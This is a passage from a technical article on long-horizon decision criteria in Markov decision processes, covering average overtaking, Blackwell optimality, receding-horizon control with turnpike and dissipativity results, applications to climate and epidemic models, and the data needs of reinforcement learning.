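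Average overtaking takes the mean of the two leads, 2 − c and −c, which is 1 − c. Left is therefore optimal exactly when c is at most 1. The 0-discount criterion gives the same result, because left's discounted lead, 2/(1 + γ) − c, also tends to 1 − c. In finite MDPs, the same policies are always optimal under both criteria. Blackwell's criterion is stricter and breaks the tie at c = 1 in favor of left, which is slightly ahead at every discount factor below 1.

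Going right gives the left-hand stream one step late, plus c to compensate for the wait. The stream averages a reward of 1 per step, so a one-step delay loses 1, which is why the dividing line is at c = 1.

### Which criteria the axioms allow

One could still suspect that average overtaking is just one convenient choice among many. Jonsson tests this with five axioms for ranking reward streams:

1. A stream that is higher at some date and lower at none is better.
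2. Swapping the rewards of two dates makes no difference.
3. If u cut off after n steps is better than v cut off after n steps, for every n from some point on, then u is at least as good as v.
4. Putting the same reward in front of both streams does not change their ranking.
5. Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking.

The average reward violates the first axiom and discounting violates the second. The third is a weaker version of a requirement that Brock used.

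Jonsson's Theorem 1 covers any criterion that satisfies all five axioms. If a stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy under such a criterion, then it is also at least as good as every other under average overtaking. The criterion may leave some policies unranked that average overtaking ranks.

The left-or-right example shows why. Suppose a criterion ranks right at least as high as left, so that c, 2, 0, 2, 0, … is at least as good as 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Axiom 4 lets us put c in front of both, so c, c, 2, 0, 2, 0, … is at least as good as right, and hence at least as good as left. But this new stream differs from left only in its first two steps, which are c, c instead of 2, 0. Axioms 2 and 5 make 2, 0 worth the same as 1, 1, so c must be at least 1 by axiom 1. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that left can be at least as good as right only if c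 is at most 1.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimum exists. Overtaking satisfies all five axioms, but under it there is no optimum when c is between 0 and 2. Jonsson guarantees an optimum by also requiring that the criterion compare every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce, and that arbitrarily small changes in reward not cause jumps in the ranking. Average overtaking is then the only possible criterion on those streams. The argument relies on each stream being a repeating pattern plus a part that tends to zero.

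### Why nobody can write down a complete ranking

The axiom of choice guarantees that there are rankings of all bounded streams, including irregular ones, that respect improvements and treat all dates alike. But William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) proved that nobody can define such a ranking explicitly, even for streams made up only of 0s and 1s.

The obstacle appears if one generates a stream by tossing a fair coin forever, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and compares it with its mirror image, which swaps the 1s and 0s. All dates count alike, so reordering finitely many tosses can't affect which stream is better. By a theorem of probability theory, an event that no such reordering affects has probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, each stream has the same probability of being better than the other. These probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and the two streams tie with probability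 1.

If a stream begins with 0 and ties with its mirror image, changing that 0 to 1 improves the stream and worsens its mirror image, so the stream now wins. Making this change to every such stream produces almost all the streams that begin with 1, which are half of the total. A stream therefore wins with probability at least one half, which contradicts the earlier result that this probability is 0.

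The only remaining possibility is that "the stream wins" has no probability. Proving that such events exist requires some form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that an object exists without showing how to construct it. Lauwers reaches the same conclusion using another kind of set that nobody can construct.

For finite MDPs this does no harm, because the streams of stationary policies are regular enough for average overtaking to compare them all.

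### Policies that are best for every discount factor close to 1

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the steps of the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023).

For a stationary policy, let r be the list of expected rewards in each state and P the table of transition probabilities. The policy's values v satisfy the linear equations v = r + γPv, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise, so there is a last discount factor below 1 at which the values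 of any two of them cross. Beyond it, the ranking never changes, and a policy that is optimal at one discount factor is optimal at all higher ones.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also clear up a common confusion. In their example an agent chooses among three streams:

| Option | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

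B beats A for discount factors γ between 1/4 and 1/2. C never beats A but equals it at γ = 3/4. A is the only Blackwell optimal choice, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards, but solving the problem at γ = 3/4 may still give C. The authors therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In this example it is 3/4, not 1/2.

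They also show that the optimal choice can switch between two actions any number of times as the discount factor rises, and that the switches can occur at any chosen discount factors. One therefore can't infer the limiting policy from the pattern at moderate discount factors.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to models that reason step by step. For any finite collection of tasks, there is a single discount factor close enough to 1 for all of them, and a Blackwell optimal policy is then also optimal without discounting. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model can be right 90% of the time after 100 steps or 80% of the time after 10. The longer attempt is better for every discount factor above about 0.9987. If two attempts are equally reliable, discounting still favours the shorter one.

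### How close to 1 is close enough?

The answer depends on the size of the numbers in the MDP. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the tightest general bound so far. It uses the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. Suppose the MDP has n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Any policy that is optimal at an interest rate below

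$$\frac{1}{4\,W\,M^{\,n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}}$$

is Blackwell optimal. For ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in tenths, this is about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 13 trillion steps.

Much of this enormous number is real, not an artefact of the proof. One of their hard cases amounts to a lottery. At each step an agent can sit idle for a reward of 0 or pay 19 for a ticket. A ticket wins only if nine 1-in-10 draws in a row succeed, a one-in-a-billion chance, and the winner collects 1 per step for ever. (Adding 9 to every reward brings them all within the range from −10 to 10 without affecting the choice.) Buying a ticket is worthwhile only if the agent values the endless income at more than 19 billion, which takes an effective horizon of about 13 billion steps. An agent with a shorter horizon sits idle for ever, while one with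 a longer horizon keeps buying tickets until it wins.

The bound and the lottery differ by a factor of about a thousand in this case, and Allamigeon and colleagues leave the gap as an open problem. Chance makes a great difference, since with ten states and the same rewards but no randomness, the bound on the interest rate is about 1 in 18,500. The exact threshold for deterministic problems as the number of states grows is also an open problem.

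Their analysis also places the criteria on a ladder that Arthur Veinott introduced in the 1960s. At low interest rates, the value of a policy has the form

$$\frac{V_{-1}}{\rho} + V_0 + V_1\,\rho + V_2\,\rho^2 + \dots$$

The first coefficient is the average reward. The second is the bias, which measures how much reward the policy collects early on compared with its long-run average. The average-reward criterion uses only the first coefficient, and the 0-discount criterion uses the second to break ties. Blackwell's criterion continues through the remaining coefficients in order, although in an MDP with n states it never needs to go beyond V with index n − 2. In the left-or-right example, the first coefficients are equal and the second coefficients differ by 1 − c. When c = 1, the second coefficients are also equal, and the third breaks the tie in favor of left.

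A tie like this makes the threshold very sensitive to errors in the model. At c = 1, left is best for every discount factor. At c = 1.001, right is Blackwell optimal, but it beats left only when the discount factor is above 0.998. No finite number of noisy measurements can establish that c is exactly 1 rather than slightly more.

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study an agent that has to learn the MDP and can get from any state to any other. They give an algorithm whose probability of recommending a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal goes to zero. But the agent can stop after a finite time and certify its answer at any chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy is Bellman optimal. In each state, a Bellman optimal policy takes an action that is at least as good as the alternatives on average reward and, where those tie, on bias. The same condition applies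 to an agent that only wants the best average reward, so this less demanding criterion does not make certification easier.

### When the best policy never stops switching

Blackwell's proof works only when there are finitely many states. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, discuss an example from Martin Puterman's textbook that resembles the voucher. In state i, an agent can move to state i + 1 and collect nothing, or stay and collect 1 − 1/i. An agent with discount factor γ moves on until i is about 1/√(1 − γ), then stays forever. It stops at about state 10 when γ = 0.99 and state 100 when γ = 0.9999. Because the stopping point keeps rising as γ approaches 1, no policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1. Every stationary policy that doesn't randomise has a long-run average reward below 1, but an agent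 that stays i times in each state i before moving on averages exactly 1.

Even with finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist if the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its worst-case reward. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, construct a robust MDP with no Blackwell optimal policy. The agent has two actions, each with its own set of possible probabilities, and the boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often. As γ rises, the worst case for each action moves along its boundary. Each time the two worst cases coincide, the better action changes, so the optimal policy switches infinitely often before γ reaches 1.

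The switches affect the reward less and less as the discount factor approaches 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if the worst case for each state and action can vary independently, some stationary policy comes within any chosen margin of the best reward per step for all discount factors close enough to 1. The policies that do this for every margin are exactly those with the best worst-case average. The endless switching disappears if the designer describes the uncertainty with polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, because such functions cannot oscillate infinitely often. Practically all uncertainty sets in use can be described this way.

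A more serious failure can occur when the worst cases for different actions are linked. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt a game called the Big Match, in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to continue or stop. The rewards depend on an unknown number p between 0 and 1, which stays fixed throughout. Continuing gives an average reward of p per round. Once the agent stops, it makes no more choices and receives the same reward every round for ever, which is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to stop at once or continue for ever gets an average of 1/2 per round, whatever p is.

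The best stationary policy for a discounting agent is to stop in each round with a small probability that shrinks to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. This policy guarantees a discounted value of 1/2 per round. But if p = 1, the agent collects 1 per round until it stops and 0 from then on, so its long-run average is 0 however close γ is to 1. The agent stops late enough to secure its discounted value, but the rewards it collects before stopping have no effect on the long-run average.

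### The case for discounting and the case against it

Discounting avoids most of these difficulties because it gives every bounded stream a finite value and so ranks every pair. According to *Sustainable Development* (2013), no alternative had yet matched its clarity, consistency and tractability, while overtaking and Ramsey's criterion leave many reasonable paths unranked. Tjalling Koopmans gave discounting its standard axioms in 1960, but Tapan Mitra, in a remark printed in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, recalls that Koopmans was "quite uncomfortable" with the result.

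The main objection to discounting is that it makes the distant future almost worthless. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (1993) illustrates this with the claim that the world's annual output, discounted at 5% a year over 200 years, shrinks to the price of a good apartment. The arithmetic is wrong, because 200 years at 5% divides a sum by about 17,300, which turns the roughly $25 trillion of the early 1990s into about $1.4 billion. Reaching the price of an apartment would take about 370 years. The objection still holds, since few people would accept $1.4 billion as the value of everything the world produces in a year.

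The strength of the objection depends on whose rewards are being discounted. If they are the welfare of different generations, a discount factor favours some people over others because of when they were born. If they are the earnings of one machine that may break down, the discount factor can represent the chance that it survives. Often the discount factor represents neither, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications people introduce it only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce noise. The agent's choices may then depend on a number that nobody chose for its meaning. Blackwell optimality is attractive because it removes that dependence.

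In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) requires that neither the present nor the future alone determine the ranking of reward streams. Discounting fails this requirement because sufficiently distant rewards can't overturn a strict preference, and the average reward fails it because only distant rewards count. The resulting criterion adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the far future.

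This compromise can bring back the problem of the voucher. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can switch once, for good, to a project that yields nothing for 100 steps and 1.5 per step afterwards. It ranks plans by the discounted sum at γ = 0.9 plus the long-run average. Never switching is worth 10 + 1 = 11. Switching after 50 steps is worth about 9.95 + 1.5 = 11.45. Switching later is worth slightly more, because a delay adds to the discounted sum without changing the long-run average, so no plan is best. An agent that reconsiders at every step always prefers to wait longer, so it never switches and ends up with 11.

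## How close does repeated replanning come to the best endless plan?

As the voucher example showed, an agent can replan every day and end up with nothing. But in many other problems, replanning does only slightly worse than the best endless plan. A small example shows how large the gap is and how it depends on the window.

In a simple example, the state is a single number x that doubles at every step unless the planner applies a push u, which makes the next state 2x + u. Each step has a cost of x² + u², which penalizes both distance from zero and pushing. There is no terminal cost, meaning no penalty on the state in which a plan ends.

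Let p_N x² be the least possible cost of N steps from state x. With a one-step window, a push costs something now and brings its benefit only after the window has ended. The planner therefore doesn't push, and p₁ = 1. With a longer window, it chooses u to minimise x² + u² + p_{N−1}(2x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{2p_{N-1}}{1+p_{N-1}}\,x, \qquad x^{+} = \frac{2}{1+p_{N-1}}\,x, \qquad p_N = 1+\frac{4p_{N-1}}{1+p_{N-1}}$$

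where x⁺ is the next state. The values of p run 1, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.23 and converge to 2 + √5, or about 4.236. This limit is the cost of the best endless plan from x = 1.

The replanner uses only the first push of each plan, so it multiplies the state x by the same factor at every step. With a window of three steps, it halves x each time, and the cost of each step is 3.25x². These costs form a geometric series that sums to 3.25/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 4.33 times the square of the starting state.

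| Window | Push | Next state | Total cost from x = 1 | Excess over the best endless plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2x | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | −x | x | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4.333 | 2.3% |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.238 | 0.05% |
| 5 | −1.615x | 0.385x | 4.23611 | 0.001% |
| endless | −1.618x | 0.382x | 4.23607 | 0 |

The two-step planner behaves like the voucher holder. From x = 1, it plans to hold the state at 1 for one step and then stop pushing, for a total cost of 3. The state would then double, but the plan's cost doesn't include that. At the next step the planner makes the same plan again, so the state stays at 1 forever and the planner incurs a cost of 2 at every step. Adding one step to the window brings the state down to zero. Each step added to the window after that reduces the excess cost by a factor of about 47.

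### A bound on the cost of replanning

For most systems nobody can write down the planner's behaviour like this. Control theorists use a test that needs only the planned costs. Write V_N(x) for the cost of the best N-step plan from x, and ℓ(x, u) for the cost of the step that the planner actually takes. The test asks whether there is a number α between 0 and 1 such that, at every step,

$$V_N(x) - V_N(x^{+}) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\ell(x,u)$$

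The condition requires the planned cost to fall after each step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost. For an endless plan this holds with α = 1, because the cost of the step just taken is no longer ahead. A planner with a finite window adds a new step at the far end each time it replans, and the cost of that step reduces the fall. The condition allows for this by letting α be less than 1, so it is called the relaxed dynamic programming inequality.

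The bound follows by adding the inequality up over the first K steps. The planned costs in the middle cancel, which leaves

$$\alpha \sum_{n=0}^{K-1} \ell(x_n,u_n) \;\le\; V_N(x_0) - V_N(x_K) \;\le\; V_N(x_0) \;\le\; V_\infty(x_0)$$

The last two steps assume that no cost is negative, which means that a planned cost is never below zero and N steps can't cost more than an endless run. Dividing by α shows that the replanner's total cost is at most 1/α times that of the best endless plan. In *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, Pannek and Worthmann (2011) also use the inequality to prove that the state settles at its target if the cost of a step grows with the distance from the target.

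In the doubling example, α is −3 for a window of one step, 0 for two, 0.92 for three and 0.99 for four. For three steps, the bound allows an excess of 8%, while the actual excess is 2.3%.

Whether α approaches 1 as the window grows depends on how expensive it is to fix a bad state compared with living in it. Suppose there is a number B such that, from every state and for every window, the best plan costs at most B times the cheapest single step in that state. In the doubling example B is 4.24. Along an optimal plan, each step then accounts for at least a share 1/B of the cost still to come, so the remaining cost shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/B per step. By the end of a long plan, the state is one in which a step costs very little, and extending the plan by one step is cheap too. Working this through gives

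$$\alpha \;\ge\; 1-(B-1)^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{B}\right)^{N-2}$$

which tends to 1 as N grows.

A faulty machine shows what B means. The fault costs 0.01 per step, and a one-time repair costs 1. A planner with a window of 99 steps or fewer never makes the repair, because 99 steps with the fault cost only 0.99, so it incurs the 0.01 per step for ever. With a window of 101 steps, it repairs the machine immediately. Here B is 100. If a plant has many machines with ever smaller faults, each costing 1 to repair, then no B covers them all, so no window is long enough for every machine.

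The general formula is very cautious. In the doubling example, it guarantees a positive α only for windows of at least 11 steps, although three are enough. Even the exact test can fail where replanning works. Pannek and Worthmann study a system with a two-number state and a three-step window. From some starting states, the planned cost rises after the first step, but the state still goes quickly to zero. When they compare planned costs two steps apart instead of one, the test succeeds from every starting state. The inequality can also be checked while the system is running, because it uses only quantities that the controller already computes. Pannek and Worthmann also consider carrying out several steps of each plan before replanning, which can improve the guarantee but may leave the system more exposed to disturbances.

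### What a terminal cost does

If the terminal cost equals the cost of the best endless plan from the state at the end of the window, replanning gives the optimal path with any window, even a single step. In the doubling example, a one-step planner with a terminal cost of 4.236x² multiplies the state by 0.382, as the endless planner does. With a terminal cost of 3x², it behaves like the three-step planner above, because two more steps would cost 3x².

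In this example, setting the terminal cost too low does more harm than setting it too high. If it is x² or less, the one-step planner never brings the state to zero. If it is 10x², more than twice the right amount, the planner pushes too hard, but the total cost is only 5% above the minimum. Even an infinite terminal cost, which forces every plan to end at zero, adds just 18%. With a two-step window, the same requirement adds 0.3%, because a wrong terminal cost affects the first push less when the end of the plan is further away.

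This is why designers often choose a terminal cost that overestimates the remaining cost. The usual condition is that from any state the planner can take some step whose cost, plus the terminal cost of the next state, is no more than the terminal cost of the current state. Moving the window forward then never adds to the planned cost, and the inequality holds with α = 1. However, the planned cost now includes the terminal cost and may be higher than the cost of the best endless plan. The bound therefore guarantees that the system settles, but no longer shows how close the path is to optimal.

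A good terminal cost is hard to find for a complicated system. According to Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions*, practitioners frequently leave terminal costs and restrictions out, partly because these also add computation and can reduce the set of states from which the controller works. (Restrictions on the final state matter mainly for safety, and a later section deals with them.)

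### When even the best state costs something

In the doubling example, the system can stay at zero without incurring any cost. A factory has no such state, because even its best steady operation uses energy and earns revenue at every step. Engineers call MPC with this kind of general objective economic MPC. Total costs may then grow without limit whatever the planner does, so the comparison has to use average cost or the overtaking criterion from the previous section.

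A fishery example shows how replanning behaves in such a problem. Faulwasser and Grüne take it from Cliff and Vincent (1973). In continuous time, the stock x grows at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, which can range from 0 to 5. The net return per unit of time is 2xu − 2u − x, the value of the catch minus the cost of fishing and a charge for the stock.

The stock x stays steady only when the fishing rate u is 5 − x. The return is then −2x² + 11x − 10, which reaches its maximum of 5.125 at a stock of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. This steady state is called the turnpike, and a long optimal plan moves to it as quickly as possible from any starting stock and stays there for most of the plan's length.

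Every plan ends by running the stock down, because the total return doesn't account for the poor state in which this leaves the fishery. Fishing at the full rate of 5 earns 9x − 10 per unit of time, which is more than 5.125 as long as the stock is above 1.68. The stock takes 0.23 time units to fall from 2.75 to 1.68, so the best plan switches to full fishing 0.23 time units before its end. This adds 0.93 to the total return.

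An agent that replans continuously with a window longer than 0.23 never carries out the run-down, because it always comes later in the current plan. The agent keeps fishing at 2.25 forever and never collects the extra 0.93 that every plan includes. An agent with a fixed end date, say after 10 time units, follows the same steady course until time 9.77 and then runs the stock down.

With a shorter window, the end phase begins immediately. The agent fishes at the full rate when the stock is above a certain level and stops when it falls below that level, so the stock stays there.

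| Window | Stock at which the replanner settles | Return per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.083 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.143 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.200 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.231 or longer | 2.75 | 5.125 |

Lengthening the window past 0.231 makes no further difference to the agent's behaviour, although it makes the plans look quite different.

Faulwasser and Grüne compare versions of the fishery with different end conditions and find that a plan leaves the turnpike whenever those conditions don't fit it. For example, a plan that must end with a stock of 3 leaves the turnpike even if the turnpike is the best state to be in. In the original fishery, the run-down disappears if each unit of stock left at the end earns a reward of 1.27, which is what an extra unit is worth at the turnpike.

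### Why the turnpike exists

The general explanation uses an idea from physics. A system is dissipative if it can't produce energy but only release what it has stored. For a planning problem, let x̄ and ū be the best steady state and the action that maintains it. Strict dissipativity means that there is a function S of the state, with some lowest level, such that every step satisfies

$$S(x^{+}) - S(x) \;\le\; \ell(x,u) - \ell(\bar x,\bar u) - a(d)$$

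Here d is the distance from the steady state, and a(d) is positive whenever d is. A step can therefore have a lower loss than the steady state only if it reduces S. S can't fall without limit, so this can't continue for ever, and each step spent away from the steady state adds an extra loss.

In the fishery, S(x) = 2x − 2 ln x. Substituting the growth law into the return gives, exactly,

$$\text{return} = 5.125 - 2(x-2.75)^2 - \frac{dS}{dt}$$

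The agent earns the steady return, minus a penalty for keeping the stock away from 2.75, plus whatever it takes out of the store. Fishing the stock down from 2.75 to 1.68 releases 1.15 from the store and incurs a penalty of 0.22, which leaves the 0.93 found above.

The formula also limits how long an optimal plan can stay away from the turnpike. Starting at 2.75, the agent could earn 5.125 throughout without doing anything special. A better plan must offset all its penalties from the store, which can release at most 1.48 at that stock. The penalty is at least 0.5 per unit of time when the plan is more than 0.5 from the turnpike, so it can spend no more than about 3 time units that far away, whether it lasts 10 units or 10,000. The true figure is 0.15. This is the general definition of a steady-state turnpike: for any tolerance, the time that optimal plans spend further than that from the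 steady state has a limit that doesn't depend on the plan's length.

The turnpike then bounds the replanner's average cost. Suppose an optimal plan of N − 1 steps passes close to the steady state. Waiting there for one more step makes it a plan of N steps, so V_N exceeds V_{N−1} by at most the steady cost plus a small error. The replanner's step at time t has cost exactly V_N(x_t) − V_{N−1}(x_{t+1}), which is therefore at most V_N(x_t) − V_N(x_{t+1}) plus the steady cost and the error. The differences telescope when summed over time, so the long-run average cost is at most the steady cost plus the error, which vanishes as the window grows.

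Schwenkel and colleagues extend this argument to systems with bounded disturbances. Their controller plans for an undisturbed version of the system and uses a separate feedback rule to keep the real state in a tube around the planned path. The error term again vanishes as the window grows, but the benchmark is now the best steady state that leaves enough room for the whole tube to stay within the limits.

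### How fast the error shrinks

For linear systems with quadratic costs, the error shrinks exponentially. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, compare the replanned path with the exact solution, for systems that may have infinitely many dimensions, such as the temperature distribution in a plate. Their planner looks ahead for a time T, replans after every interval τ, and uses a terminal cost that values the final state at its marginal worth at the turnpike. If the end of the whole run is far away, the difference between the two paths is at most

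$$M\,e^{-\lambda(2T-\tau)} \times \text{initial distance from the turnpike}$$

where M and λ depend on the system but not on T. The rate λ can be anything below the rate at which the optimally controlled system itself settles. Lengthening the window therefore helps twice over, once because the state at the end of the window is closer to the turnpike, and again because whatever error remains there has less influence on the present.

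The doubling example fits this pattern. Its turnpike is zero, where the marginal cost is also zero, so the terminal cost is zero too. The optimal path shrinks by a factor of 0.382 per step, and each extra step in the window multiplies the error in the push by about 0.382², or 0.146. The excess cost is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls by a factor of about 47 with each extra step.

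Errors near the end of the window have so little effect on the first step that a planner can calculate the later parts of the plan less precisely. Faulwasser and Grüne describe a controller for a heated plate that uses a fine grid for the part of the plan it will carry out and an increasingly coarse one for the rest. This barely reduces the accuracy of the part it carries out.

### Systems with random disturbances

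In a system under constant random disturbance, a stationary process takes the place of the steady state. The state keeps moving, but its probability distribution stays the same. Schießl, Selder and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC*, extend the turnpike argument to this case without terminal conditions. They prove that the replanned system approaches a neighbourhood of the best stationary process, and that a longer window makes the neighbourhood smaller. This holds for the distribution of the state or for individual paths, depending on how one measures distance.

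The replanner's average cost is within an error ν(N) of the best process's, and this error vanishes as the window N grows. The bound on its total excess cost grows by ν(N) with every step of the run. The doubling example shows why one can't expect better. With a random disturbance of variance 1 added to every step, the three-step planner's long-run average cost is 4.333 per step, while the best possible is 4.236. After 1,000 steps, its total cost is about 97 above the best possible. Without the disturbance, its total excess from x = 1 was 0.1. The excess is 2.3% in both cases, but with the disturbance the total excess grows without limit. The two-step planner does much worse because it never corrects a disturbance, so the state wanders ever further from zero.

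Schießl and colleagues simulated 20,000 paths of a small nonlinear system over 150 steps. As the planning window grew from three to four to five steps, the distribution of the state came closer to that of the stationary process. They could not prove that this system is dissipative, so the simulation suggests that the behaviour extends somewhat beyond what the theorem establishes.

### A climate model and an epidemic

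Two applications show how far such results carry over to large models for which nobody has verified the assumptions. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (Kellett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) applies replanning to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. The planner chooses a savings rate and a rate of emissions cuts for every five-year step. As the window grows from 10 steps to 20, 40 and 60, the replanned path gets closer to the start of a single 120-step plan.

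Nordhaus's own program solves the problem once, over 60 or 100 steps. It fixes the savings rate in the last ten steps near its turnpike value, because the plan would otherwise use up the capital stock before the end. Kellett and colleagues conjecture a performance guarantee for the replanned version but have no proof, since DICE discounts the future and its equations change over time.

*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a COVID-19 epidemic in a country of 60 million people, using data from Italy in January 2021. Every day the controller sets how open society is and how many people to vaccinate. Its objective penalizes restrictions, deaths and overfull hospitals, with no terminal cost. With a 35-day window, the controller imposes the strictest lockdown for about 45 days and then reopens gradually.

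| Window in days | Total cost over 149 days |
|---|---|
| 7 | 179,214,867 |
| 14 | 178,986,027 |
| 28 | 178,949,225 |
| 35 | 178,947,193 |
| 49 | 178,951,068 |
| 70 | 178,950,115 |

The cost is lowest with a 35-day window, but the differences above 28 days are about 0.002%. Melhani and colleagues attribute the slight rise after 35 days to the solver, which sometimes stops at a slightly worse solution when the problem is large. The rise therefore isn't evidence that longer windows do harm.

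They conclude that the controller is robust to the choice of window, because all six costs lie within 0.15% of one another. That spread is small partly because of how the cost function weights deaths. The penalty for each day's deaths is 100 times the square of their number, or about 12 million on the first day, and those early deaths result largely from infections that have already happened. A day of full lockdown adds only 8,000. The gap between the 7-day and 35-day windows, about 268,000, equals the penalty for 33 days of full lockdown. The simulation also starts with hospitals nearly full, so the danger is apparent even within a 7-day window. An outbreak with few patients at the start would be a harder test for a short window.

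Plans made for 30, 60, 90 and 120 days show the same end phase as the fishery. Each plan lifts the lockdown too early, as its last day approaches, because infections after that day are not counted. Melhani and colleagues call the lockdown the turnpike, but it is a worse state than an open society without the disease, so it is better understood as the path to that state. They show the turnpike behaviour numerically but do not prove that the model meets the theorems' conditions.

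### Where the guarantees stop

Schwenkel and colleagues list the conditions. The problem must be strictly dissipative. From every permitted starting state, the system must be able to approach the best steady state exponentially fast. Close to that state, the controller must be able to steer from any point to any other in a fixed number of steps. The steady state must lie strictly inside the limits on states and actions, and the cost function must be continuous. The window must also be long enough, but the theorem itself doesn't give the required length for a particular case.

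A low cost doesn't imply that the system is under control. If the only cost in the doubling system is u² per step for pushing, then the best endless plan is never to push. A replanner with any window follows that plan exactly, while the state keeps doubling. Breiten and Pfeiffer exclude such cases by assuming detectability, which means roughly that anything that can grow without limit must affect the cost.

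The voucher example fails the dissipativity condition. The agent collects 0 per day both while it waits and after it has cashed the voucher, so it can stay away from its final state forever without any loss, which strict dissipativity rules out.

Windows of any length can fail if the best way to operate is a cycle instead of a steady state. Suppose an agent waits in a depot and collects 0.5 per step. At any time it can leave for good and start a job that alternates between paying 1 for materials and collecting 3 on delivery, for an average of 1 per step. With a window of three steps, leaving immediately gives −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, while waiting one step and then leaving gives 0.5 − 1 + 3 = 2.5. The agent therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it stays in the depot forever and earns half of what it could. The same happens with every odd window, however long, because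 leaving immediately would make the plan end just after a payment for materials, whereas with any even window the agent leaves at once.

In the left-or-right example, a window of the wrong length led to one bad choice, so the agent lost reward only once. Here the agent repeats the bad choice at every step, so the loss grows without limit. Lengthening the window by an even number of steps doesn't help, however large the number, but adding a terminal reward does. If the planner assigns a terminal reward of 2 to materials it has paid for but not yet delivered, the agent leaves the depot immediately with every window, even one of a single step.

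## Do agents that learn do better with a longer horizon?

The guarantees for replanning assume that the agent's model is correct. An agent that learns from experience has only an estimated model, so a longer window lets it consider more of the future but also exposes its plans to more of the model's errors. With little data, the best window is often much shorter than the task.

### How much data a longer horizon needs

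Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn which actions earn reward by trying them. In the finite-horizon version, the agent plays many episodes of H steps each in an MDP whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. As with the office robot, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the agent learns separate values for each number of steps remaining. Its policy gives an action for each state and time step.

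In a standard method, the agent estimates transition probabilities before each episode from how often each action has led to each next state. It then runs backward induction on this estimated model, adding a bonus to the value of every action that is larger the less often it has tried that action. It plays the next episode with the resulting policy. The bonus leads the agent to keep trying unfamiliar actions until it knows their value.

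Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, give the current bound for this kind of method. Regret is the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with one that knew the MDP from the start. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm's expected regret is at most a constant times √(H³SAK) once K is large. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. For a small enough error ε, and a failure probability δ that isn't extremely small, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best is proportional to

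$$\frac{H^3 S A \,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the number of episodes by eight if ε stays the same. Much of this increase comes from the larger possible reward, since an episode of H steps can earn up to H. If the permitted error grows in proportion to H, the H³ becomes H, and doubling the horizon only doubles the number of episodes. The remaining factor of H arises because the bound covers cases where the transition probabilities differ at every step, so the agent has to learn H separate tables.

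If the probabilities are the same at every step and an episode's total reward is at most 1, the regret bound doesn't have to depend on the horizon H. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove a bound of √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithmic factors that don't involve H. So a long horizon doesn't in itself require more data. But with ten states and two actions, the second term is 800 million. Since an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, the bound is informative only after more than 800 million episodes.

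### Values that don't depend on themselves

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not use a model. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent moves its estimate V(s) a fraction α of the way towards r + γV(s′). This target contains V(s′), so the agent learns partly from its own estimates. That can go wrong if the agent stores its values in shared weights instead of a table and learns from data that a different policy produced.

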